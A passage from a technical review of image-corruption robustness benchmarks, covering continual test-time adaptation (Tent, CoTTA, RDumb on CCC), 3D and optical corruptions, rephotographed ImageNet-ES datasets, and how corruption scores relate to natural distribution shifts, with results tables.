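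On CIFAR-10-C, Tent does better than re-estimation alone at the start of the stream of corruptions but can do worse later. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), lists the errors for each corruption. On the first, Gaussian noise, Tent has an error of 24.8% and re-estimation alone has 28.1%. On the twelfth, contrast, Tent's error is 20.3% and re-estimation's is 12.6%. Over the whole stream, their errors are 20.7% and 20.4%, so Tent's extra training did not reduce the overall error.

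CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues designed for such streams, has two defences. It keeps a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the adapting network's weights. It trains the adapting network to match the teacher's steadier predictions. It also resets a small random selection of weights to their original values at every step.

### Continually Changing Corruptions

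Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argue in *RDumb* that the usual streams are too short to show whether such defences work. The standard ImageNet version joins the 15 corruptions at severity 5 into one sequence of 750,000 images. Difficulty also jumps from one corruption to the next, so accuracy could fall either because the network is deteriorating or because the images have become harder.

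Press and colleagues' benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), holds the difficulty steady. Every image gets two corruptions, each at one of 21 strengths from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. That makes 441 combinations of strengths for each of 210 ordered pairs of corruptions. They applied every combination to 5,000 validation images, producing more than 463 million corrupted images, and measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 without adaptation.

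To turn motion blur into Gaussian noise, for example, the program repeatedly either weakens the blur or strengthens the noise by 0.25, whichever keeps ResNet-50's accuracy closer to a target. The targets are 34% (easy), 17% (medium) and 2% (hard). Each step lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, depending on the speed. Three orders of corruptions for each speed and difficulty make 27 runs of 7.5 million images each.

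Press and colleagues say a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same network without adaptation. Most methods collapsed by that definition. The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracy in percent, with results on the older stream of 750,000 images for comparison.

| Method | Older stream | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
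| Re-estimation only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is a variant of Tent that skips uncertain predictions and predictions too similar to earlier ones. It performs very well on the older stream, but on medium CCC its accuracy ends up close to chance. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights, which prevents collapse in ResNet-50 but not in every network. With a Vision Transformer on medium CCC, EATA scores 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model. Re-estimation alone never collapses in the table, because it learns nothing from one batch to the next and so can't accumulate errors.

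To study why accuracy collapses, Press and colleagues analysed a tiny network with one normalisation layer and one linear layer. Minimising entropy makes its weights grow steadily, and depending on the noise in the data, accuracy either settles at a high level or rises and then collapses. The weights of a ResNet-50 also grew, but explosively only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size cannot serve as an early warning.

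### Resetting the network

RDumb is ETA, except that it restores the original weights every 1,000 batches. It has the highest accuracy in every column of the table. Resetting does little harm because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after only about 200 batches, and its accuracy then declines slowly. Press and colleagues chose the interval on the four validation corruptions, where intervals from 500 to 2,000 batches gave nearly the same accuracy.

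RDumb beats EATA by only a small margin on ResNet-50, and resetting does not always prevent collapse. On hard CCC, a Swin transformer scores 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% with no adaptation, which is a collapse by the paper's definition. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case. The drops matter for a system that has to be reliable at every moment, even if they hardly affect the average. Still, a method that can't beat periodic resetting has not solved long-term adaptation.

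### Results in 2026

The survey by Maharana and colleagues lists these errors for ResNet-50 on an ImageNet-C stream, at severity 5 only:

| Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 |
| Re-estimation only | 65.2 |
| Tent | 62.5 |
| EATA | 58.8 |
| CoTTA | 56.2 |
| PALM | 55.2 |
| RMT | 54.8 |

PALM uses the network's uncertainty to choose which layers to adapt, and RMT is a teacher method whose loss is less sensitive to wrong labels. The best method in the list still misclassifies more than half of these images.

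Tent improves on re-estimation under the usual protocol that Maharana and colleagues describe, but on Press and colleagues' older stream its error is 84.4%, worse than with no adaptation. Most of this difference is probably due to the length of the stream. The usual protocol has 5,000 images per corruption, a tenth as many as Press and colleagues used, so Tent has less time to deteriorate. EATA, which is more stable, has nearly the same error on both streams (58.8% and 58.2%).

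Test length may also explain a disagreement about whether CoTTA is stable. Maharana and colleagues call it stable because it holds up over ten rounds of CIFAR-10-C, but those rounds contain only 1.5 million small images, a fifth as many as in a CCC run. Their ImageNet-C list doesn't include RDumb, whose error on the longer stream was 53.5%. That is slightly lower than the best entry's error, but the set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison.

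Maharana and colleagues also conclude that methods built around batch normalisation fail on transformers. This is true of methods that re-estimate averages, but too broad if it includes entropy minimisation. RDumb, which uses entropy minimisation, raised a Vision Transformer's accuracy on medium CCC from 42.0% to 50.2%.

### Why adapted scores need their own ranking

An unadapted score measures how well a fixed network classifies one image with an unknown corruption, whereas an adapted score measures how well a network and an adaptation method perform together when many images share a corruption. Only the adapted score depends on the batch size, the order of the images and the length of the stream.

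The two can rank training methods differently, as Schneider and colleagues' mCE figures for ResNet-50 show.

| Training | No adaptation | 8 images | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

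Adversarial noise training outperforms AugMix without adaptation, but AugMix does better once both models are adapted, even on only eight images. One possible reason is that noise training already shifts the stored averages towards those of noisy images, leaving less for adaptation to correct.

In a shared ranking, an ordinary ResNet-50 with full adaptation (62.2) would also place above an unadapted one trained on adversarial noise (63.4). That order would suit a factory camera with a dirty lens, which takes thousands of pictures with the same defect, but not a website that receives single photographs from strangers, where the corruptions arrive mixed and the ordinary network's advantage disappears. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting scores for no adaptation, adaptation on eight images and full adaptation side by side, so that users can find the one that matches their situation.

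## Corruptions modelled on scenes, lenses and cameras

All the scores so far come from corruptions applied to a photograph as a flat grid of pixels, with blur and fog that don't depend on how far away objects are. Later suites simulate more of the scene or the lens, and some researchers have rephotographed the test images with a real camera.

### Fog, focus and movement in 3DCC

3DCC has 20 corruptions. Seventeen use either a depth map, which gives the distance to the object at each pixel, or a full 3D mesh of the scene. The other three, in the last row of the table, work on the flat image.

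| Type | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Depth of field | Focus on the near part of the scene, focus on the far part |
| Camera motion | Movement parallel to the image, movement towards or away from the scene |
| Lighting | Flash, shadow, several light sources |
| Video | Two kinds of compression, bit errors |
| Weather | Fog |
| Viewpoint | Field of view, roll, pitch, jitter |
| Objects | Occlusion, scale |
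| Noise | Low-light noise, ISO noise, reduced colour depth |

The fog follows a standard optical model:

$$I=R\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

R is the clean colour value of a pixel, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, and β sets how thick the fog is. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

Suppose β is 0.03 per metre and A is 0.9, and the scene has a fence post 5 metres away and a tree 50 metres away, both dark (R = 0.2). The transmission is 0.86 for the post and 0.22 for the tree. The post's value rises to 0.30 and the tree's to 0.74, so the tree nearly vanishes into the fog. A difference of 0.3 between neighbouring pixels shrinks to 0.26 on the post and 0.07 on the tree, whereas ImageNet-C's formula would reduce both differences by the same factor. However, the 3DCC model assumes equally thick fog everywhere, so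 it leaves out the drifting patches that ImageNet-C's fog map imitates.

To simulate depth of field, the program splits the scene into layers by distance and picks one region to keep sharp. It blurs each layer according to its distance from that region, then recombines the layers. This takes 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 images on one GPU, compared with 0.54 seconds for ordinary defocus blur.

The program simulates camera motion by turning the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moving a virtual camera along a path, and rendering the view from several positions. It fills the gaps that open behind foreground objects and combines the views into one blurred image. Nearby objects blur more because of parallax. If a camera with a focal length of 250 pixels slides 2 centimetres sideways during the exposure, an object 1 metre away shifts by 5 pixels and one 10 metres away by half a pixel.

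The objection to flat blur doesn't apply to every photograph. A camera that rotates without changing position blurs near and far objects equally. Defocus also stops varying with distance beyond the hyperfocal distance, which Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, put at several metres for car lenses. Depth therefore matters most when objects are close, as they are inside a room.

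### Estimating depth from one photograph

ImageNet has no depth maps, so ImageNet-3DCC, the 3DCC version of the ImageNet validation set, uses depth estimated by MiDaS, a neural network that predicts it from a single picture. Some 3DCC corruptions need more than estimated depth. For example, moving the camera so that a plant hides a fridge requires a labelled mesh of the room.

The fog equation has distance in its exponent, so errors in estimated depth can have a large effect. If the network places the tree at 75 metres instead of 50, the transmission drops from 0.22 to 0.11, which halves the light from the tree. The same 50% error for the post changes the transmission only from 0.86 to 0.80. An error at an object's outline is probably worse for depth of field, because part of the object then gets the background's blur.

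The designers checked the effect of using estimated depth on 1,280 images of scanned rooms with known depth. They made three corruptions twice, once with the true depth and once with estimated depth, and a model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. That is good enough for comparing averages, but the check covers only indoor scenes. Many ImageNet images show animals outdoors, with grass and fur that have no clean edges.

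### Comparison with professional rendering

To test whether 3DCC's effects are realistic, the designers compared them with those of Adobe After Effects, commercial software for photorealistic effects. They made 200 near-focused and far-focused images with each. A model's errors on the 3DCC images and the After Effects images had a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was much lower when they replaced the 3DCC images with ImageNet-C's defocus blur or shot noise.

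This is good evidence that the depth-of-field effect resembles careful rendering, but it covers two of the 20 corruptions and compares two kinds of simulation. The model also predicted surface normals, the direction each visible surface faces, instead of classifying images. A blurred edge might matter much more for that task than for recognising a dog.

Training results from *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* suggest the same limit. The table shows a surface-normal model's errors on the After Effects images and on OASIS, a collection of ordinary photographs. The columns use different units, and lower is better in both.

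| Training | After Effects images | OASIS photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No added corruptions | 7.84 | 24.42 |
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| ImageNet-C and 3D corruptions | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Training on 3D corruptions helps a lot on the rendered images, which have the same kind of depth-of-field effect as the training images. It doesn't help on the ordinary photographs from OASIS, although the scores there are noisy because the dataset has few labelled points per image.

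The two suites also do not test clearly separate weaknesses. The designers correlated the surface-normal model's errors between pairs of corruptions and found an average correlation of 0.32 within ImageNet-C, 0.28 within 3DCC and 0.30 between the two suites. By this measure, a 3DCC corruption is about as similar to an ImageNet-C corruption as two ImageNet-C corruptions are to each other.

For classifiers, the 3D versions seem to change few conclusions. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists mCE scores on both suites for a range of networks, and eleven of its baselines rank in the same order on each, apart from one tie on ImageNet-C. The eleven range from the small MobileNetV2 (86.2 on ImageNet-C and 82.8 on ImageNet-3DCC) to ConvNeXt (53.6 and 53.1). None of them was trained specifically on noise, and results for noise training do differ between the suites. Adversarial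 noise training beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two do about equally well on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helps less on ImageNet-3DCC.

### Blur from imperfect lenses

ImageNet-C's defocus blur spreads each point of light into an even disk. Real lenses produce less regular shapes. Coma gives the point a tail like a comet's, astigmatism stretches it along a line, and trefoil gives it three corners. The shape can also differ between red, green and blue light.

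Müller, Braun and Keuper built a benchmark of such effects, OpticsBench. They start from the error W that a lens adds to a wave of light and write it as a weighted sum of standard shapes, the Zernike polynomials Z. The blur kernel h, the pattern into which the lens spreads a single point, then follows from a Fourier transform. In its usual form, the calculation is

$$W=\lambda\sum_k a_k Z_k,\qquad h=\Big|\,\mathcal{F}\big\{P\,e^{-2\pi i W/\lambda}\big\}\Big|^2$$

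Here λ is the wavelength, the weights a determine the strength of each aberration, and P is 1 inside the lens opening and 0 outside it. Eight Zernike shapes at five severities give 40 kernels, which the benchmark groups into four corruptions: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus combined with spherical aberration.

The researchers matched each kernel to ImageNet-C's disk-shaped kernel at the same severity to separate the effect of shape from that of size. They compared how much fine detail survived in the kernels and in test charts blurred with them, then tested 70 networks on a million images.

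The networks' rankings on the lens corruptions agreed only weakly with their ranking on the disk, with an average Kendall's τ (a measure of rank agreement) of 0.276. If no networks are tied, about 64% of pairs of networks come in the same order on both tests, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

Other results in the same paper make this problem with the disk look less serious. Müller and colleagues list the accuracies of five very different networks on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. At severity 3, the order on each lens corruption differs from the order on the disk in only one of the ten pairs of networks, and the two networks in that pair are within about a point of each other on the disk. Many of the 70 networks probably have similar accuracies too, so small differences would be enough to change their order. The disk may be adequate for telling a robust network from a fragile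 one, but not for choosing between two similar ones.

Training shows more clearly that the shape of the blur matters. Müller and colleagues trained a DenseNet on images blurred with the lens kernels. At severity 3, its accuracy rose by 28 to 30 points on the four lens corruptions and by 18 points on the disk blur, which it had not seen in training. Most of the benefit, but far from all, carried over to a blur of a different shape.

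The kernels are simulated rather than measured from real lenses. Each contains a single Zernike shape, while real lenses mix several. The same kernel is applied to the whole image, although real blur changes from the centre to the edge. The strongest settings also produce more blur than a real lens would normally cause across an entire image.

### Photographing the test images again

A simulation edits a picture after some camera has already taken it. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, instead changed the camera settings and the lighting while taking new pictures. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the ceiling lamps on and off. They varied three settings:

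- ISO, the sensor's sensitivity to light, which adds noise as it rises
- shutter speed, the length of the exposure
- aperture, the size of the lens opening

ImageNet-ES contains 202,000 photographs. For each picture under each lighting condition, it includes five shots with automatic exposure, plus shots at 64 manual combinations of settings in the validation half and 27 in the test half.

Because a screen gives off its own light, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeated the experiment with printed pictures. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs of 1,000 prints under six lighting conditions. The table gives accuracies in percent on the test pictures of both datasets. The manual columns average over all 27 settings.

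| Network | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Print, automatic | Print, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Average of 12 networks | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

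Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for photos of the screen, perhaps because the bright screen in a dark room skewed the camera's light meter reading.

The 2024 experiments also tested whether augmentation designed for ImageNet-C helps with real camera settings. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 further on a small set of ImageNet pictures, with and without the augmentations, and sometimes replaced half the pictures with photographs from the validation half of ImageNet-ES. AugMix and DeepAugment together, with some basic colour edits, raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 51.0% to 57.4%, but ImageNet-ES accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.1%. Training on the camera photographs raised ImageNet-ES accuracy to 55.8%, but ImageNet-C accuracy to only 51.8%.

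Baek and colleagues take this as evidence that digital augmentations don't cover real camera shifts. Their table of pretrained networks suggests otherwise, since the ResNet-50 with full DeepAugment and AugMix training is 11 points better than the plain one on the manual screen photographs. They list the augmented network as pretrained on a larger dataset, which could explain part of its lead. But their negative result comes from brief extra training on about 1,000 pictures, which may be too little for these methods to work.

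Adapting the classifier to the photographs doesn't reliably help either. On ImageNet-ES with automatic exposure, re-estimating the batch normalisation averages or running Tent lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% on the original pictures to 49.0% on photographs of a screen and 37.7% on photographs of prints, both taken with automatic exposure. Adding digital changes of brightness, hue and saturation to the adaptation methods mostly made them worse. Im and colleagues conclude that no later processing can restore information that the sensor did not record.

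*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can predict the ISO, shutter speed and aperture of ImageNet-ES photographs from a network's internal features with accuracy well above chance.

### How print size changes the result

A photograph of a printed picture also depends on how the picture was printed. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) rephotographed 20 of the ImageNet-ES Diverse pictures, printing them in two ways and photographing each print both with a wide view and with the lens zoomed in. The first way printed each pixel as one dot at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide came out less than an inch across. The second made every picture 5.1 inches wide.

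They also tested Lens, the method that ImageNet-ES Diverse was used to showcase. Lens takes a photograph at each setting and keeps the one the classifier is most confident about. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that would result if someone who knew the right label chose the setting for each picture and network. All figures are percentages, averaged over 12 networks.

| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best setting per picture |
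|---|---|---|---|
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| Released ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4 | 49.0 | 74.6 |

With the wide view, printing the same pictures larger raises accuracy under automatic exposure by 32 points, with the lighting and classifier unchanged. The 21-point advantage of Lens in the released benchmark also disappears in all four new set-ups. It didn't return when Yuan and colleagues photographed physical scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog.

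Twenty pictures are too few for precise figures, and the lighting did not match the original. Something else must differ too, because even the set-up meant to imitate the original gives 53.9% instead of 28.4%. But a gap of 32 points is far too large to be explained by the small sample. Much of the difficulty of ImageNet-ES Diverse may come from small, blurry prints. If so, its low scores are weaker evidence of the effects of lighting and sensor settings.

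The last column suggests that better camera control could still help, but it overstates the benefit. Choosing the best of 27 photographs using the correct label gives a classifier 27 chances to be right, and some of those successes will be luck.

### Realism against control

Real photographs contain actual sensor noise and light, but they allow less of the control that makes ImageNet-C useful. When someone prints a picture and photographs it, the paper, ink, framing and crop change along with the light and camera settings. Yuan and colleagues' results show how much these changes can matter.

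Photographing images also takes longer than generating them. Müller and colleagues' program makes the million OpticsBench images in about two hours on a desktop computer, whereas for ImageNet-ES the pauses between shots, lighting changes and pictures alone add up to about 60 hours. The time photography takes limits how many different pictures a benchmark can include. The 54,000 manual test photographs in ImageNet-ES show only 1,000 pictures, so a difference of half a point between two methods means little.

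Photographing a screen or a print with a real camera doesn't overcome the objection that ImageNet-C is flat, because the screen or print is flat too. A wide aperture can't keep the foreground sharp while blurring the background, as it would in a real scene. 3DCC gets the geometry roughly right, but its optics are simulated. ImageNet-ES uses real optics to photograph a flat image. The four scale models had real optics and real depth, but building a large benchmark that way would take thousands of objects.

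For most purposes, simulation with estimated depth seems the better choice, as long as a smaller set of real photographs confirms the main result. The exception is a camera fault that nobody knows how to simulate.

### Sorting corruptions by their cause

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* sorts corruptions into four classes by cause. The examples in the table include camera faults from another benchmark.

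| Cause | ImageNet-C corruptions | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Snow, frost, fog | Spatter |
| Sensor and optics | The noises and blurs | A damaged focus motor |
| Image processing and compression | Brightness, contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG | A white-balance fault |
| Transmission and system | None | Memory faults, a damaged cable |

Combining the four causes with the label for visible effect gives 12 groups. Corruptions get both labels because a model may cope with smoothing by a camera's software but fail on blur from a badly focused lens, although the two look alike.

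ImageNet-C has no test of images that arrive incomplete or scrambled, so its cell in the last row is empty. 3DCC covers a little of this with its bit errors in video.

Some of the assignments are debatable. Frost on a window counts as environment, but the view through frosted glass counts as sensor and optics. Brightness counts as image processing, although Hendrycks and Dietterich meant it to imitate daylight. In this taxonomy, the placement of mixed cases is a matter of convention. The classes also describe only where damage usually starts, so they aren't proof of what caused a particular model's errors.

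### Object detection and driving scenes

Researchers soon applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to object detection, where a model must also find each object and draw a box around it. According to the taxonomy's survey of benchmarks, Michaelis and colleagues (2019) adapted the code to images of any size and made corrupted versions of the datasets COCO, PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes (street scenes). Later suites cover infrared images and 3D detection for self-driving cars, and the 3D detection suite has 27 corruptions.

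Several different benchmarks share the name COCO-C. Michaelis and colleagues applied 19 corruptions at five severities to each of the 5,000 COCO validation images, producing 475,000 test images. Another version applies one corruption at one severity to each image, so it has only 5,000 test images. A third uses camera faults instead of the ImageNet-C functions.

Corruptions that move parts of the image cause a new problem in object detection. An elastic transform shifts the objects, but the benchmarks don't move the labelled boxes to match, so a detector that draws a perfect box around a shifted object can lose points.

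Scene geometry also allows tests that can't be made from a 2D image alone. One 3DCC test moves a virtual camera around scanned rooms so that furniture gradually hides an object from segmentation models, which assign every pixel to an object or a surface. One model's score for a fridge stayed the same until half of the fridge was hidden, while its score for a couch fell steadily from the start.

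## Do corruption scores predict performance on natural images?

ImageNet-C would be most useful if scores on its simulated corruptions also predicted performance on unaltered images from new sources. One 2020 paper found almost no link between the two on new photographs of the ImageNet categories. Another paper from that year found that methods that raise ImageNet-C scores also improve performance on real blurry photographs and on artworks. Both results seem sound, but they concern different kinds of images.

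Several natural test sets reuse ImageNet's categories without altering any images:

- ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure to get new photographs.
- ObjectNet shows objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 categories.
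- ImageNet-Sketch consists of hand-drawn sketches.

People do about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original photographs, but networks lose 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. Some of that loss may come from how ImageNetV2's photographs were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues cite later work that found a statistical bias in the selection and put the loss at 3.6 points after correcting for it.

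### A test of 204 networks

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested 204 networks in 213 conditions, making about a billion predictions. It lists 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training, 86 with a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data, which leaves ten unaccounted for. The conditions included 38 types of corruption and seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from video frames.

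Among the ordinary networks, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 on the logit scale) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (r² = 0.95). The researchers therefore compared effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts. Across the networks with special training or extra data, they correlated effective robustness on corrupted images with effective robustness on each natural test set.

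The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2's new photographs was 0.24, so the first accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the second. For ObjectNet the correlation was −0.01. It was higher for single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust (0.61) and YTBB-Robust (0.52), which uses YouTube clips.

The table shows some of the networks. The last column is effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in percentage points.

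| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on corruptions (%) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet categories | 76.2 | 47.3 | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram images | 82.7 | 60.8 | 1.6 |
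| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2 | 53.5 | −0.2 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raises accuracy on corruptions by nearly 17 points but barely changes the result on ImageNetV2. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work, as the last row shows. The benefit was also small. The most accurate network in the study, trained with 300 million extra images, narrowed the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

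More training data alone doesn't seem to improve effective robustness. The researchers trained networks on between half and 1/32 of the ImageNet training images, and on 500, 250 or 125 of its categories. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't. They caution that more data might help only when the dataset is larger than ImageNet.

The correlation is low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varies so little between networks. It lies between about −1.4 and 2.1 for nearly every network in the study, and ordinary ResNet-50s from different sources range from −0.8 to 0.3. When chance differences between training runs are that large compared with the whole range, no measure could predict the values well. The correlation of 0.24 is therefore a poor estimate of any underlying relationship, but the augmentation methods still hardly changed the networks' performance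 on ImageNetV2.

### Individual corruptions as predictors

An average over 38 corruptions could hide a few good predictors, so the study also computed the correlation for each corruption separately. These are some of the results for the official ImageNet-C files.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
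| Saturate | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Pixelation | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| JPEG | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Scores on the brightness and saturate corruptions predict performance on ImageNetV2 much better than scores on noise do. But training on brightened images doesn't help on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 trained that way has an effective robustness of −0.3, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. Brightness scores may be predictive because brightening is a mild change that affects networks much as new photographs do.

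The correlations also depend on how the corrupted images were generated. When the researchers generated the brightness corruption in memory with their own code, its correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.34 for ImageNetV2 and from 0.48 to 0.11 for ObjectNet. A predictor this sensitive to software is hard to rely on, especially since it is one of the best of several dozen candidates.

### Blurry photographs and artworks

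In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues argued against a sharp division between synthetic and natural robustness. To test simulated blur against real blur, they collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for the names of 100 ImageNet categories together with the word "blurry". The table compares errors on these photographs with errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs and on ImageNet-R. All columns except mCE are error rates in percent.

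| Network and training | Clean | mCE | Simulated blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 23.9 | 76.7 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 25.4 | 69.3 | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Pretraining on 21,000 categories | 22.4 | 65.8 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
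| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 21.7 | 69.3 | 58 | 54.3 | 58.7 |

Every method in the paper that reduces error on simulated blur also reduces it on real blur. Across the paper's ten networks (the eight above, one adversarially trained and one with self-attention), the error rates on simulated and real blur have a correlation of about 0.87. DeepAugment with AugMix has the best result but a slightly higher clean error than ordinary training, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage.

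The simulation exaggerates the improvement, though. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. The test has only 1,000 photographs, so each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to rank the four networks with error rates between 54.2% and 54.8%.

The gain is larger on the artworks in ImageNet-R, where DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error from 63.9% to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories stays at about 8%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* also reports a gain on ImageNet-R, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the combination. This is a clear exception to the paper's general finding that robustness methods help little on natural shifts.

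ImageNet-C scores do not reliably predict performance on ImageNet-R. Models pretrained on 21,000 categories and models trained with AugMix have almost the same mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, but their error rates on ImageNet-R are 62.8% and 58.9%, respectively. Training on Stylized ImageNet gives slightly worse results than training with speckle noise on ImageNet-C, but results 3.6 points better on ImageNet-R. The methods that help most with the artworks in ImageNet-R disturb texture, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary networks depend on texture too much.

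Pretraining on Instagram images lowered a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But people post many drawings and toys on Instagram, so the pretraining data may have included images like those in ImageNet-R.

### Shifts that augmentation doesn't help with

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested networks on shifts that mostly preserve texture. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 20 types of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in the US, Canada and Mexico. Its error was 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the error on the French pictures to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shops have different architecture and signs, which a network can't learn from distorted pictures of North American shops. Pictures from an older camera raised the ordinary network's error by only 1.4 points, so there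 was little for any method to improve.

The average score of a ResNet-50 fell from 77.6 on unshifted photographs of clothing to 55.1 on photographs with changes in size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom. The augmentation methods raised the latter score by at most about 2 points, and they raised the score on unshifted photographs by a similar amount. Augmentation also helped only a little on ImageNet-A, where DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy from 2.2% to 3.9%, while pretraining on 21,000 categories raised it to 11.4%.

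Hendrycks and colleagues call the gains on real blur and ImageNet-R "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That is fair for blur and texture, but their results for shopfronts and clothing show that pictures can change in many other ways. They acknowledge this, concluding that no method helped consistently and recommending tests on several kinds of shift.

### Broader and better balanced benchmarks

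ImageNet-C may be a poor selection of corruptions. To test this, Laugros and colleagues assembled thousands of alternative benchmarks from their 40 corruptions, which they had sorted into six categories. For each benchmark, they measured how many points of accuracy 21 networks lost on average, then correlated these losses with the same networks' losses on five natural test sets.

The table gives average correlations for groups of 1,000 random benchmarks. The last column gives the range for the two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

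| Natural test set | 2 categories, 3 corruptions each | 6 categories, 1 each | 6 categories, 3 each | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
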